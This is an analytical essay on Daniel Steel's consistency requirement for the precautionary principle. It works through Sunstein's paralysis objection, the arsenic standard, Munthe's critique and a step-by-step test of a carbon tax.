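# Daniel Steel's consistency requirement: testing a precaution by the principle that prescribes it

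## The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids everything

The precautionary principle, popularly summarized as "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules that call for action against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. It comes from environmental policy. German governments used a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and the countries around the North Sea adopted a version for pollutants in 1987. By the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), variations on the idea had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because there was no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came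 it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Critics, most prominently Sunstein, think the principle defeats itself. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks seems to forbid precautions along with the dangers they are meant to prevent. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that a precaution is justified only if the version of the principle that prescribes it does not also count against it. Whether this answer works depends on how one states the principle, and people have stated it in very different ways.

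### Two statements of different strength

The best-known official wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

The main rival dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wrote that people should take precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. They added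 that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

Rio is much weaker than Wingspread. It covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures, and it rules out only one excuse for inaction, scientific uncertainty. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who run a risky activity and take no precautions still conform fully to Rio, so long as they do not defend themselves by citing scientific uncertainty. The Wingspread sentence has no threshold of seriousness and no mention of cost, and it requires action.

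There is some dispute about how extreme Wingspread is. The full statement also calls for an open and democratic process and for consideration of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". *Social Listening and its Issues* (2025) also argues that an abstract principle always operates alongside other laws and legal tests, so nobody should read it as overriding everything else. That seems right as a description of legal practice, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the principle itself to guide their decisions, because the other laws and tests then help determine the decision.

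### The three parts of a version

Philosophers deal with this variety by taking the statements apart. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle*, traces the method to papers by Per Sandin and Neil Manson, who found the same skeleton under nearly all the wordings:

*If an activity could lead to a harm at least as bad as H, and the evidence for the link is at least as good as K, then take measure R.*

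H is the harm condition, which sets how bad an outcome must be before the rule applies. K is the knowledge condition, which sets how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be. R is the remedy. Specifying all three gives a version of the principle.

Suppose the worry is that genetically modified salmon will escape from fish farms and do irreversible damage to wild stocks. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel gives two sample versions of the principle that can be applied to this case. Under the first, the government should ban an activity if it is possible that the activity leads to irreversible harm. Nobody can exclude the possibility that escaped salmon would do lasting damage, so the farms close. Under the second, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, people should switch to a feasible alternative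 where one exists. A regulator would then need evidence, such as a study of how the modified fish compete with wild ones. Even with that evidence, the farmers would only have to change to another stock, and they would not have to do anything if no workable alternative existed. The threat and the harm condition are the same in both cases, so the first version closes the industry and the second requires at most a modest change of practice because their knowledge conditions and remedies differ.

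The harm condition can also vary. A government might reserve its rule for catastrophes, or extend it to any measurable decline in the wild population. The knowledge condition and the remedy vary just as widely. Manson, reviewing Steel's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, lists knowledge conditions that range from "precedents indicate the technology causes the effect" to the absence of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, that the technology is harmless. Remedies include postponement, a ban and further research. Turner and Hartzell add measures to reduce the damage while the activity continues, and schemes set up in advance to repair it afterwards.

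Turner and Hartzell find all three parts of the Wingspread statement of the precautionary principle vague, and they doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible. Their worry about the knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of a threat the principle requires, is a good one. If the condition requires very little evidence, every activity poses a threat, but if it requires a lot, the principle applies only once the science is largely in, although it was meant to allow action before then. A usable version has to set the threshold somewhere in between, and the principle's general form doesn't specify where.

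### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, as sensible. He attacks a strong version that requires regulation of anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Under this version, the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but the threshold is minimal.

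1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Leaving a suspect activity alone carries such a risk, which is why someone proposed to regulate it.
3. Regulating the activity carries such a risk too.
4. Intermediate measures carry some of each.
5. So the principle forbids inaction, regulation and everything in between.
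6. A principle that forbids every option gives no guidance.

Premise 3 needs the most support, and one of Sunstein's cases shows how he provides it. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. That is an ordinary dispute about whether a safety measure is worth the money, but the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would drive people off local water systems and onto private wells, which have high levels of contamination. The stricter limit could therefore increase some people's exposure to arsenic.

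The expense of regulation may also shorten some lives by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates that one statistical life is lost for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At $200 million a year, the first figure implies about 29 deaths annually and the last implies four. With 29 deaths and the low estimate of six lives saved, the new limit causes more deaths than it prevents, but it looks well worth its cost if it causes only four and the worst case for the old limit is true. A rule that requires a response to any plausible risk gives no basis for choosing between these scenarios, since both are plausible.

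Sunstein does not vouch for any of the figures and concedes that the link between regulatory spending and mortality is disputed. His argument only requires that reasonable people believe in the link. This is a very low standard of evidence, but the strong principle applies the same standard to arsenic, so its defenders can hardly ask for a higher one when the suspected harm comes from regulation.

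In his other cases, too, the precaution can cause harm. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones. A ban on nuclear power is likely to mean more coal, and substitutes for asbestos have hazards of their own. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* (2019) applies the charge to climate policy. Unchecked emissions will probably contribute to many deaths, but cutting them might bring economic changes that leave many people worse off, so Sunstein's strong principle requires governments both to cut emissions and to refrain from cutting them. These cases do not prove that every regulation has a plausible harmful side effect, and someone could argue that there are exceptions. But the argument from cost applies to any expensive regulation, so an exception would have to be inexpensive as well as free of harmful side effects.

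Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the principle helpful. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than new technology, and attend to whichever danger comes easily to mind. When they consider only one risk, the principle appears to give guidance. In *Precautions & nature* (2008) he charges the principle with incoherence, writing that it "condemns the very steps that it requires".

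### The dilemma, and Steel's reply to its first half

Steel combines two criticisms of the principle into what he calls the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, the principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Critics call this true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. On a strong reading, the principle requires precaution against any serious and scientifically plausible environmental hazard. Critics consider this rule substantial but self-defeating, for the reasons Sunstein gives.

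Most defenders had disputed the second half of the objection, and Steel finds their replies inadequate. Some propose a fixed minimum of evidence, below which the principle does not apply. This removes far-fetched worries, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the remedy's side effects reaches the same minimum. Sandin suggests that the context of each use makes one danger salient. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision. He adds that doing so helps critics like Sunstein, who say the principle looks coherent only to people fixated on one threat at a time.

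Another defence relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that regulating is itself something a government does, so any harm a regulation causes falls under the weightier duty not to do harm, while the case for regulating rests on the lighter duty to prevent it. This is the reverse of what the defender wanted. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner more cautiously restricts the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe with minimal sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel grants that this is coherent. But hardly anyone would refuse a certain escape from disaster that required so little, and real disputes involve hard trade-offs, so Gardiner's version avoids self-defeat but becomes nearly trivial.

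Steel answers the charge of triviality with what he calls the meta-precautionary principle, which forbids treating uncertainty as grounds for not acting against a serious threat. It resembles the weak reading, but Steel uses it to restrict how a regulator may decide, rather than to settle whether the arsenic limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. It excludes methods that lead to delay when probabilities are missing. The main one is exclusive reliance on cost-benefit analysis, under which a precaution is warranted only if someone can show that its expected benefits (their size multiplied by their probability) exceed its expected costs. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the loss has a probability above 1 percent. If the science can only narrow that probability to a range from 0.1 to 10 percent, nobody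 can show that the measure passes, and a government that requires this to be shown will wait. Since people do recommend deciding this way, a principle that rules it out is not trivial.

Steel's case for the precautionary principle is historical. In a passage quoted in Boyer's 2019 review of the book, Steel says that long and costly delays over serious environmental problems have been common, while rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation are "relatively rare". Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, thinks this leaves the theory without an ethical foundation, because it never explains why people should bother with precaution. This objection has force against the book as a whole, but it does not revive the charge that the principle is trivial, since a rule can lack a foundation and still forbid something that people do.

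### Steel's three components

The meta-precautionary principle is the first of three components in Steel's account, and he regards it as the most fundamental. The second is the three-part rule, whose blanks he fills in case by case. Neither resolves the second half of the dilemma, because a government could reject every method that stalls, write down a perfectly clear version of the principle, and still find that this version rules out the remedy it prescribes.

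Steel uses the third component, proportionality, to answer the charge of self-defeat. The rough idea that the aggressiveness of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat was already familiar, and some defenders had used it to point out that the principle need not always mean a ban. Steel thinks this approach was right but incomplete, because Sunstein's argument works just as well against a tax or a partial restriction if its side effects are bad enough to trigger the principle. Steel therefore defines proportionality as two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency, which is meant to answer the charge, rules out a remedy if the version of the principle used to justify it also recommends against it. Efficiency favors the less costly of the remedies that remain.

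## What the requirement says and how it answers the paralysis objection

Steel developed the consistency requirement in a 2013 paper on the dilemma objection and again in his 2015 book. In the book's opening chapter, he writes that a precaution must "not be recommended against by the same version of PP" (the precautionary principle) that supports it. In a later passage, which Munthe quotes, he words the requirement slightly differently, saying that the precaution must not be "precluded by the same version of PP used to justify it".

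Both wordings depend on the phrase "the same version". A regulator who restricts a chemical because of a plausible but unproven danger can't insist on proof before counting the dangers of the restriction. Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, gives the example of a government that bans a medicine because it might be dangerous, which pushes patients onto another that might also be dangerous. If suspicion of harm was enough to justify the ban, then equal suspicion that the substitute causes equally bad harm is enough to count against the ban.

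### A formal statement

Let *a* be the suspect activity and *m* the proposed remedy. An action *triggers* a version of the principle if it has a possible outcome at least as bad as the harm condition H, and the evidence that the action would lead to that outcome is at least as good as the knowledge condition K. The requirement is then:

*A version with conditions H and K justifies remedy m against activity a only if a triggers the version and m does not.*

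The clause about *a* is just the three-part rule. Steel's addition is the clause about *m*.

A single outcome has to meet both conditions. Suppose a pesticide ban would certainly raise food prices a little, and someone describes a far-fetched way it could cause a famine. Under a version of the precautionary principle that covers catastrophes with a scientifically plausible mechanism, the price rise is too mild to matter and the famine is too speculative, so the ban passes. If agronomists found a plausible mechanism by which the ban could cause a famine, the ban would fail.

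The words "only if" also mean that a remedy can pass the test without being the right one. Where several remedies pass, efficiency means choosing the cheapest. Steel adds that cost comparisons should not turn scientific uncertainty into a reason for continual delay.

Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that the version Steel favors calls for phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. We can label this the plausible-mechanism version. If a remedy triggers it, restricting the remedy need not mean giving it up, so a remedy could be "recommended against" without being "precluded." The formal statement follows the stricter wording, but the choice makes little difference, since a scaled-down remedy is a new remedy that a regulator can test separately.

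A more serious difficulty concerns the harm condition, H. The requirement applies the same condition to the threat, which is usually to health or the environment, and to the remedy's side effects, which are often economic. Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe and how to compare the two, and complains that Steel's book largely neglects these questions. He raises this as a problem for versions of the principle in general, but I expect it to be most serious for the consistency requirement. A regulator who sets a low bar for illness and a high one for unemployment has in effect applied one version to the activity and a more lenient one to the remedy.

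### What the objection has to show

Sunstein argues against one very strong version of the principle, and he is fairly open about this. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he criticizes the principle in its "strongest and most distinctive forms". In *Precautions & nature*, he counts at least twenty definitions and places them on a continuum that starts with weak versions "to which no reasonable person could object".

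An argument against versions of the precautionary principle at one end of a continuum does not refute those in the middle. To turn it into an objection to the principle as such, a critic must claim that every version strong enough to prescribe a remedy also condemns the remedies it prescribes. Clarke comes close to asserting this in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, holding that weak versions do not differ importantly from cost-benefit analysis and that strong versions lead to paradox when applied consistently.

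One version and one remedy that pass the consistency test are enough to refute the universal claim. Boyer-Kassem describes Steel's strategy as varying the three parts of the rule to get some versions that the objection defeats and others that it doesn't.

Sunstein's own figures on arsenic show how this can happen. One version of the precautionary principle could have 60 deaths a year as its harm condition and one credible estimate as its knowledge condition. The old limit triggers this version because the worst-case estimate was more than 100 deaths a year. Under the new limit, the most pessimistic estimate of deaths from regulatory cost implies about 29 a year. Unless the shift to private wells would kill about 31 more people a year, the new limit does not meet the harm condition, so this version prescribes the stricter limit without also condemning it.

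The example doesn't explain why a government should start to act at 60 deaths a year rather than at 10 or 500, and any figure from about 30 to 100 gives the same result if the wells do no harm. A critic could fairly complain that this version's threshold is suspiciously convenient, but the universal claim is still false if any such version exists.

The example generalizes. Fix a level of harm, and let E(*a*) be the strength of the evidence that the activity would cause harm that bad, and E(*m*) the strength of the evidence that the remedy would. The activity triggers the version if E(*a*) ≥ K, and the remedy passes if E(*m*) < K. A knowledge condition that does both jobs therefore exists exactly when

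E(*m*) < E(*a*).

Any K above E(*m*) and no higher than E(*a*) will do. This assumes that people can rank the two bodies of evidence on one scale, but it is often enough to have a rough scale that runs from bare possibility through plausible mechanism to demonstrated effect.

The universal claim is therefore very demanding, because it requires that, at every level of harm, the evidence against every remedy be at least as strong as the evidence against the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point from Randall, another defender of the principle, who accuses Sunstein of assuming that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically in balance. That seems unfair to Sunstein's original argument, in which the threshold is so low that both the activity and the remedy meet it, even when the evidence against one is much stronger. But a critic who wants to extend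 the argument to all versions of the principle does need an assumption like this.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption. The encyclopedia points to historical case studies in which the possible harms of regulating and of not regulating were far from equal. Studies of this sort tend to concentrate on hazards that governments neglected, so they are weak evidence about what is typical, but a universal claim fails even if the exceptions are rare. Sunstein himself has proposed a precautionary principle restricted to catastrophic harm. If he thinks that version can guide anyone, he can't accept the universal claim either. (Peterson's formal proof that the principle conflicts with other conditions of rational choice, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, examines, is a different charge.)

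### Blocking the contradiction by definition and in substance

Part of Steel's answer is true by definition. The alleged contradiction is that the same version of the precautionary principle both prescribes and condemns a remedy. Under the consistency requirement, a version that condemns a remedy does not justify it, so the contradiction can't arise.

This works for every version, including hopeless ones. The possibility version, for example, applies to any merely possible catastrophe. Someone can always describe a possible way for a ban, a tax or a research programme to end in catastrophe, so the version applies to every remedy too, and the requirement rules out every remedy. A government that followed this version would no longer receive contradictory instructions, but it would not receive any useful ones either. Sunstein's complaint that the principle gives no guidance would still be correct.

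The definition alone would not adequately answer Sunstein, because anyone can remove the contradiction from a self-defeating rule by adding that the rule does not apply where it defeats itself. Steel's answer also requires that some versions of the precautionary principle prescribe a remedy without condemning it.

Whether any remedy passes the consistency requirement depends on facts about particular remedies. A remedy passes if its side effects fall short of H or K under a version of the principle that the threat triggers. Steel's main example is a carbon tax. Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a passing case, but economists, toxicologists and other specialists have to establish that one exists.

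A critic who gives up the universal claim could still make the weaker claim that most substantial versions of the principle condemn most of the remedies anyone would want. If true, this would still seriously weaken the principle, since governments need advice on more than one remedy. Steel's historical claim that seriously harmful overregulation has been rare is some evidence against the weaker claim, but only indirect evidence. The test depends on what people had reason to fear when they chose a remedy, and a remedy that turned out harmless may have looked dangerous at the time.

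The critic's strongest objection is probably Sunstein's argument from cost, since it applies to every expensive regulation. A moderately high harm condition answers it for regulations of ordinary size, as in the arsenic case, but the argument becomes harder to answer as costs grow. At an estimated one death for every $7 million, a regulation that costs $100 billion a year would cause about 14,000 deaths a year, which many people would call a catastrophe. Even at one death for every $50 million, it would cause 2,000. A defender of such a regulation would have to argue that the link between cost and mortality doesn't meet the knowledge condition, and hold the evidence for the original threat to the same standard.

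The requirement can also count against drastic action that people defend as a precaution. Steel's example is preemptive war, specifically the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend the invasion, the principle cannot justify it. A consistent version would be hard to find because a knowledge condition low enough to admit suspicions about a hostile state's weapons would probably also admit the fear that the war would end in disaster.

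### Why the earlier replies fell short

The inequality E(*m*) < E(*a*) also helps explain why earlier replies to the paralysis objection failed. Defenders who proposed a fixed minimum of evidence, or *de minimis* condition, were right to adjust K, but they set it without considering the remedy.

Suppose a version of the precautionary principle requires at least one sound animal study as evidence of harm. A regulator bans a food preservative because of such a study, and then an equally good study links the only available substitute to an equally serious disease. This version now prohibits both the preservative and the ban. Requiring two studies would permit the ban, but it would also permit the preservative. A higher minimum helps only if the evidence against the preservative is stronger than the evidence against its substitute, and no fixed minimum can guarantee that. This is why Steel, as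 Boyer notes, declines to adopt any fixed standard of evidence for the principle.

Sandin's appeal to context can be read more charitably than as simply ignoring antibiotic resistance. The apparent contradiction may come from describing the decision at two scales. Resistance hardly matters when a surgeon is deciding about one patient, but it matters a great deal when a hospital is deciding about all its surgical patients. Any decision rule can give different answers at different scales, so the precautionary principle would be no worse than its rivals in this respect.

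Steel replies that the objection doesn't depend on using two scales. Even if we consider only the hospital's policy, routine antibiotics prevent infections and also encourage resistant bacteria, so the strong principle recommends both adopting and rejecting the same policy under the same description. His reply seems right. The consistency requirement handles the case by counting resistance as an effect of the remedy. Routine prescription might then fail the requirement, while giving antibiotics only before operations with a high risk of infection might meet it.

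The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it is harder to dismiss. Steel objects that regulating is itself an act. A defender could respond that the polluter is doing the harm, and that the government merely enforces the polluter's duty to stop. This seems to strengthen the case for regulating, because stopping one person from injuring another is easier to justify than ordinary aid. But it doesn't address the side effects of regulation. If a ban on nuclear power leads to more coal smoke, the government's own act has helped make the people who breathe it ill.

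The distinction works better where a government has to approve a product before anyone can sell it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by John that a government's duty not to harm the population overrides its weaker duty to do good. An agency that approves a dangerous drug contributes to harm, whereas if it refuses a good one, patients arguably only miss a benefit, so here the distinction favors precaution. But it can't answer the paralysis objection in general, because many regulations do cause harm, as the coal example shows.

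Unrefined proportionality, the last of the replies, compares the strength of the remedy with the size of the threat, but whether a remedy is self-defeating depends on its side effects. Replacing one flame retardant with another is a modest measure that could be disastrous if the new chemical is highly toxic. Closing a factory is drastic, but its side effects may not come close to meeting the harm condition.

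Clarke also examines three replies to the charge of paradox, including Sandin's, finds them all unsatisfactory, and concludes that strong versions are not a suitable basis for regulation. Steel agrees that replies like Sandin's fail, but he doesn't draw Clarke's conclusion and doesn't have to, since another reply could still succeed.

### Munthe's objection that the requirement tests only remedies

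Munthe points out that the requirement, as Steel words it, is a condition on remedies. A regulator can use it to show that a version of the precautionary principle (PP) does not justify a ban, but not to show that the version itself is flawed. Munthe therefore rejects Steel's claim that consistency would "eliminate versions of PP that ban everything". If no remedy meets the requirement under some version, that version is merely "practically inert", like the rule "do not needlessly torture unicorns!", which may be valid although nobody will ever have occasion to apply it.

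Munthe had earlier proposed a separate condition, that a plausible version of the precautionary principle must not systematically ban all options. Steel treats this proposal as a misunderstanding of consistency. Munthe replies that Steel's condition concerns which remedies a given version justifies, while his own concerns which versions deserve acceptance.

Munthe is right about the wording. If every remedy triggers a version of the precautionary principle, the requirement implies that this version justifies no remedy. Concluding that anyone should reject the version takes a further premise.

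The unicorn comparison is less convincing. Nobody can violate the rule about unicorns, but a government that continued to accept the possibility version, which bans everything, would be doing wrong by its own standards whatever it did. This is a much worse defect than having no application, and it is a good reason to give the version up. Munthe's own condition reflects this.

Steel's theory supplies the missing premise outside the consistency requirement. His meta-precautionary principle excludes versions under which uncertainty leads to inaction, and he writes that this principle and proportionality both influence which version to use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel chooses a version by starting from a safety target and then adopting the least stringent knowledge condition that gives a consistently applicable version. This procedure never selects a version under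 which every remedy fails. Steel's claim therefore holds for his theory as a whole, but not for the consistency requirement alone.

Even then, the procedure eliminates a version only for the decision at hand. A version that rules out every response to one threat might still be usable against another threat that has a safe enough response. Munthe's condition, by contrast, is about versions that ban everything systematically. This difference hardly matters for the possibility version, because one can imagine a possible catastrophe in every case.

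Munthe has a further complaint that is harder to answer. The harm and knowledge conditions can be set in innumerable ways that allow some remedy to pass, and these lead to very different recommendations and costs. In the arsenic example, a harm condition of either 40 or 90 deaths a year could support the stricter limit. But if another pollutant might kill 70 people a year, only a government using the lower threshold would act against it. Proportionality provides no reason to prefer either threshold.

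Once the harm condition is in place, Steel's procedure selects the least stringent knowledge condition that works, and Boyer mentions a uniqueness theorem about suitable versions in the book's appendix. The safety target has to come from somewhere else, though, and Boyer concludes that nobody can apply Steel's proposal without making value judgments. Munthe is right that this leaves ethical work to do. But the paralysis objection was that the principle forbids everything, and a reply to that objection doesn't need to settle every ethical question.

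### What follows when a remedy fails

When a remedy fails the test, the activity does not become acceptable. Suppose the stricter arsenic limit would drive so many households onto contaminated wells that 40 people a year would die, in addition to the 29 who would die because of its cost. The total of 69 exceeds the harm condition of 60, so the new limit fails. The old limit, with a worst case of more than 100 deaths, still triggers this version of the principle. The version therefore rules out the old limit but cannot justify the new one. Although 69 deaths are fewer than 100, it does not rank the two limits, because it considers only whether each crosses the threshold, and so it gives the regulator no usable advice.

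The regulator can try a different remedy under the same version of the principle. A subsidy for small water systems might keep households from switching to wells, and the stricter limit combined with the subsidy might then meet the consistency requirement. The regulator can also change the version. With a harm condition of 80 deaths a year, the old limit still triggers the principle and the stricter limit does not. The regulator then has to apply that threshold to both the hazard and the remedy, and be willing to ignore other hazards that might kill 70 people a year.

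The regulator can also defend the remedy on other grounds. Steel distinguishes what the precautionary principle recommends in a given context from whether people should follow it there. A remedy that fails the test loses its precautionary justification, but it might still pass a cost-benefit analysis, or the law might require it.

If the regulator does none of these things, the suspect activity will usually continue, because it is already under way and stopping it takes a decision. A failed test therefore tends to favor the status quo, even though the status quo violates the version being tested. If the version fails because its knowledge condition is so low that speculation about the remedy meets it, the result is the kind of inaction under uncertainty that the meta-precautionary principle rules out. Under Steel's theory, the regulator should then look for another version.

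## How to run the test, with a carbon tax as the example

A regulator can apply the consistency requirement in six steps.

1. Choose a safety target, and define the harm condition as missing it.
2. Choose the least demanding knowledge condition under which some remedy passes.
3. Describe the remedy exactly.
4. List the harms the remedy could cause.
5. Judge those harms by the harm condition and the knowledge condition already chosen.
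6. If the remedy fails, redesign it or return to step 2.

Steps 1 and 2 come from page 30 of Steel's 2015 book, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The other four spell out what the requirement implies when applied to a real proposal. The order is slightly misleading, because nobody can know at step 2 whether any remedy passes without testing a few. In practice, a regulator starts with a very weak knowledge condition, tests remedies under it, and chooses a stricter condition if they all fail.

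Climate policy is a good example because the threat and the remedy are both large, and because Steel and his critics both use it. A carbon tax is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide released by burning fuel. It makes fossil fuels more expensive, so people burn less of them.

### Step 1: the safety target

Steel thinks it is reasonable to call the possible effects of climate change catastrophic, because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. This suggests a safety target for the example: nothing a government does or permits should severely harm many millions of people. The harm condition is then severe harm to many millions of people, and "catastrophe" will mean this until the discussion of Iraq.

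Other targets are possible. Boyer notes that Steel treats the harm condition as flexible and explicitly refuses to endorse catastrophe as the only right condition. A low-lying island state might choose as its target the survival of its own territory, which a modest rise in sea level could threaten.

The target must describe a kind of harm that the remedy could also cause, because the regulator will later apply the same harm condition to the tax. If the target is to keep warming below 2 degrees, the matching harm condition is warming above 2 degrees. A tax that caused a famine would not meet that condition, so almost any remedy would pass the test. (This is one instance of a wider worry that people can choose the conditions to suit a remedy they already favor.) A target about people who die, starve or lose their homes avoids the problem, because both a hotter climate and a bad economic policy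 can cause these harms.

### Step 2: from bare possibility to a plausible mechanism

The least demanding knowledge condition requires only that harm be possible, which gives the possibility version of the precautionary principle. Both greenhouse gas emissions and every tax on them easily trigger this version.

*Precautionary Principle*, jzhao.xyz's course notes on Neil Manson's account of the principle, illustrates this with an example. Greenhouse gases may cause a catastrophic rise in temperature, so governments should ban them at once. But a ban may lead to an economic crisis, then a world war, then a nuclear holocaust, so governments should not ban them.

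The story is about an immediate ban, but someone can tell a similar one about a tax of a dollar a ton. The tax slightly raises the price of fuel in a country with an unstable government, riots bring the government down, and its successor provokes a nuclear-armed neighbor. This sequence is extremely unlikely, but likelihood is irrelevant under the possibility version, and nobody can show that the sequence is impossible.

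Turner and Hartzell explain the difficulty using Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. Objectors reply that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid punishment, so the possibility of punishment also counts against believing. Likewise, the possibility of nuclear war counts against both taxing carbon and leaving it untaxed, since drought and mass migration in a hotter world could also end in nuclear war.

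jzhao.xyz's *Final paper for PHIL321* quotes Manson's conclusion that a catastrophic threat cannot rationally compel anyone to adopt a remedy "unless we also know" that the remedy will not have catastrophic results. Steel's requirement is easier to satisfy. Nobody could know that a tax on the world's energy supply won't be catastrophic, but the regulator only needs the evidence that it would be to fall short of the standard used for the threat. If that standard is bare possibility, the two demands are nearly the same, because the evidence falls short only when people can rule the catastrophe out. No redesign of the tax can achieve that, so the regulator has to choose a stricter knowledge condition.

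Steel's favored version requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Resnik's criteria for plausibility include coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and simplicity. Resnik distinguishes a plausible threat from a probable one, so a regulator can find a mechanism plausible without being able to say how likely it is.

Emissions meet this condition. Carbon dioxide traps heat, heat and drought reduce harvests, and rising seas flood coastal cities where many millions live. Physics or precedent supports each link. Even Sunstein, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, grants that warming could reach 4.5 degrees Celsius by 2100, with costs well over $5 trillion a year and a significant number of deaths from malaria.

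Some knowledge conditions fall between bare possibility and a plausible mechanism, so which one is "least demanding" depends on which ones the regulator considers. The course notes, for example, also list a non-negligible probability. A carbon tax might well pass under that condition, and step 2 then seems to favor that condition over a plausible mechanism. But people often use the precautionary principle because they have no usable probabilities. A knowledge condition that requires an estimate could leave them waiting for one, which the meta-precautionary principle forbids. A plausible mechanism is therefore the better choice here, though someone who reads "non-negligible" loosely, without requiring a number, could reasonably disagree.

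### Step 3: the exact remedy

A regulator can test a carbon tax only once its details are specified, because its harms depend on the rate, how quickly the rate rises, which countries join and where the money goes. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that critics find the principle has a "paralysing effect", especially when governments introduce it at a high level, where they tend to use it for yes-or-no decisions. "Should we tax carbon?" is such a question, and people can always answer it either way by pointing to a disastrous carbon tax or a sensible one.

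The example compares two carbon taxes. The *immediate tax* takes effect next January, in every country, at a rate high enough to end most use of fossil fuels within a year. The *gradual tax* starts low, rises every year on a published schedule, and reaches the same result by 2050.

Steel puts the cost of an effective carbon tax at 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050. These figures fit the gradual tax. They mean that output in 2050 would be 1 to 3.5 percent lower than without the tax, not that the economy would shrink by that much every year.

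### Step 4: harms the tax adds and harms it fails to prevent

Either tax would make heating and transport more expensive, close mines and power stations in coal regions, and push some factories into any country that failed to enforce it. It would probably also lead to more nuclear power, so the small risk of a nuclear disaster belongs on the list. So does the risk that farmers switch from food to biofuels.

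The regulator finds these harms by comparing a world with the tax to one in which emissions continue untaxed, so lost benefits count as harms. If a family can no longer afford to heat its home and someone dies, that death is a harm of the tax. But the regulator doesn't count the warming prevented in the tax's favor at this stage, just as the homes heated didn't count in coal's favor at step 2. The test is whether each option crosses a threshold, and adding up benefits and harms requires a different decision rule.

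Steel's wording leaves open whether to count only the harms a remedy adds or also the harms it fails to prevent. Suppose a government adopts a *token tax* of one dollar a ton and does nothing else about the climate. The tax costs very little and emissions barely change.

Under the plausible-mechanism version, the token tax passes if the regulator counts only the harms the tax would cause, because there is no plausible mechanism by which a tax of a dollar a ton would cause a catastrophe. If the regulator also counts the harms it would fail to prevent, the tax fails, because catastrophic warming is about as plausible with the tax as without it.

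Steel's texts support both readings. His favored version applies to an activity that "can lead to a catastrophe". Cars and power stations lead to warming, but the token tax does not. However, his first step defines the harm condition as failing to meet the safety target, and a world with only a token tax may well fail to meet it. Turner and Hartzell suggest that contributing to a risky activity could include omissions, perhaps even a failure to regulate. On that view, a government that could have adopted a stronger tax shares responsibility for the warming that a token tax allows.

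Steel's remarks about duties don't settle whether the test should count harms that a regulation fails to prevent. His point that regulating is itself an act is a good reason to count the harms a regulation adds, but it doesn't follow that the harms it fails to prevent should be ignored.

If only added harms count, the token tax is more efficient than any tax that would work, because it costs less. A ten-cent tax would be cheaper still, so the regulator would end up doing almost nothing about a threat that the principle was supposed to address.

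If the test also counts harms that a remedy fails to prevent, a remedy can fail just because the threat is severe. Suppose past emissions have already made a catastrophe plausible no matter what anyone does now. A tax that halved the number of people at risk might still leave many millions at risk, so it would fail the test, as would every other remedy. The principle would then offer no help when people most needed it.

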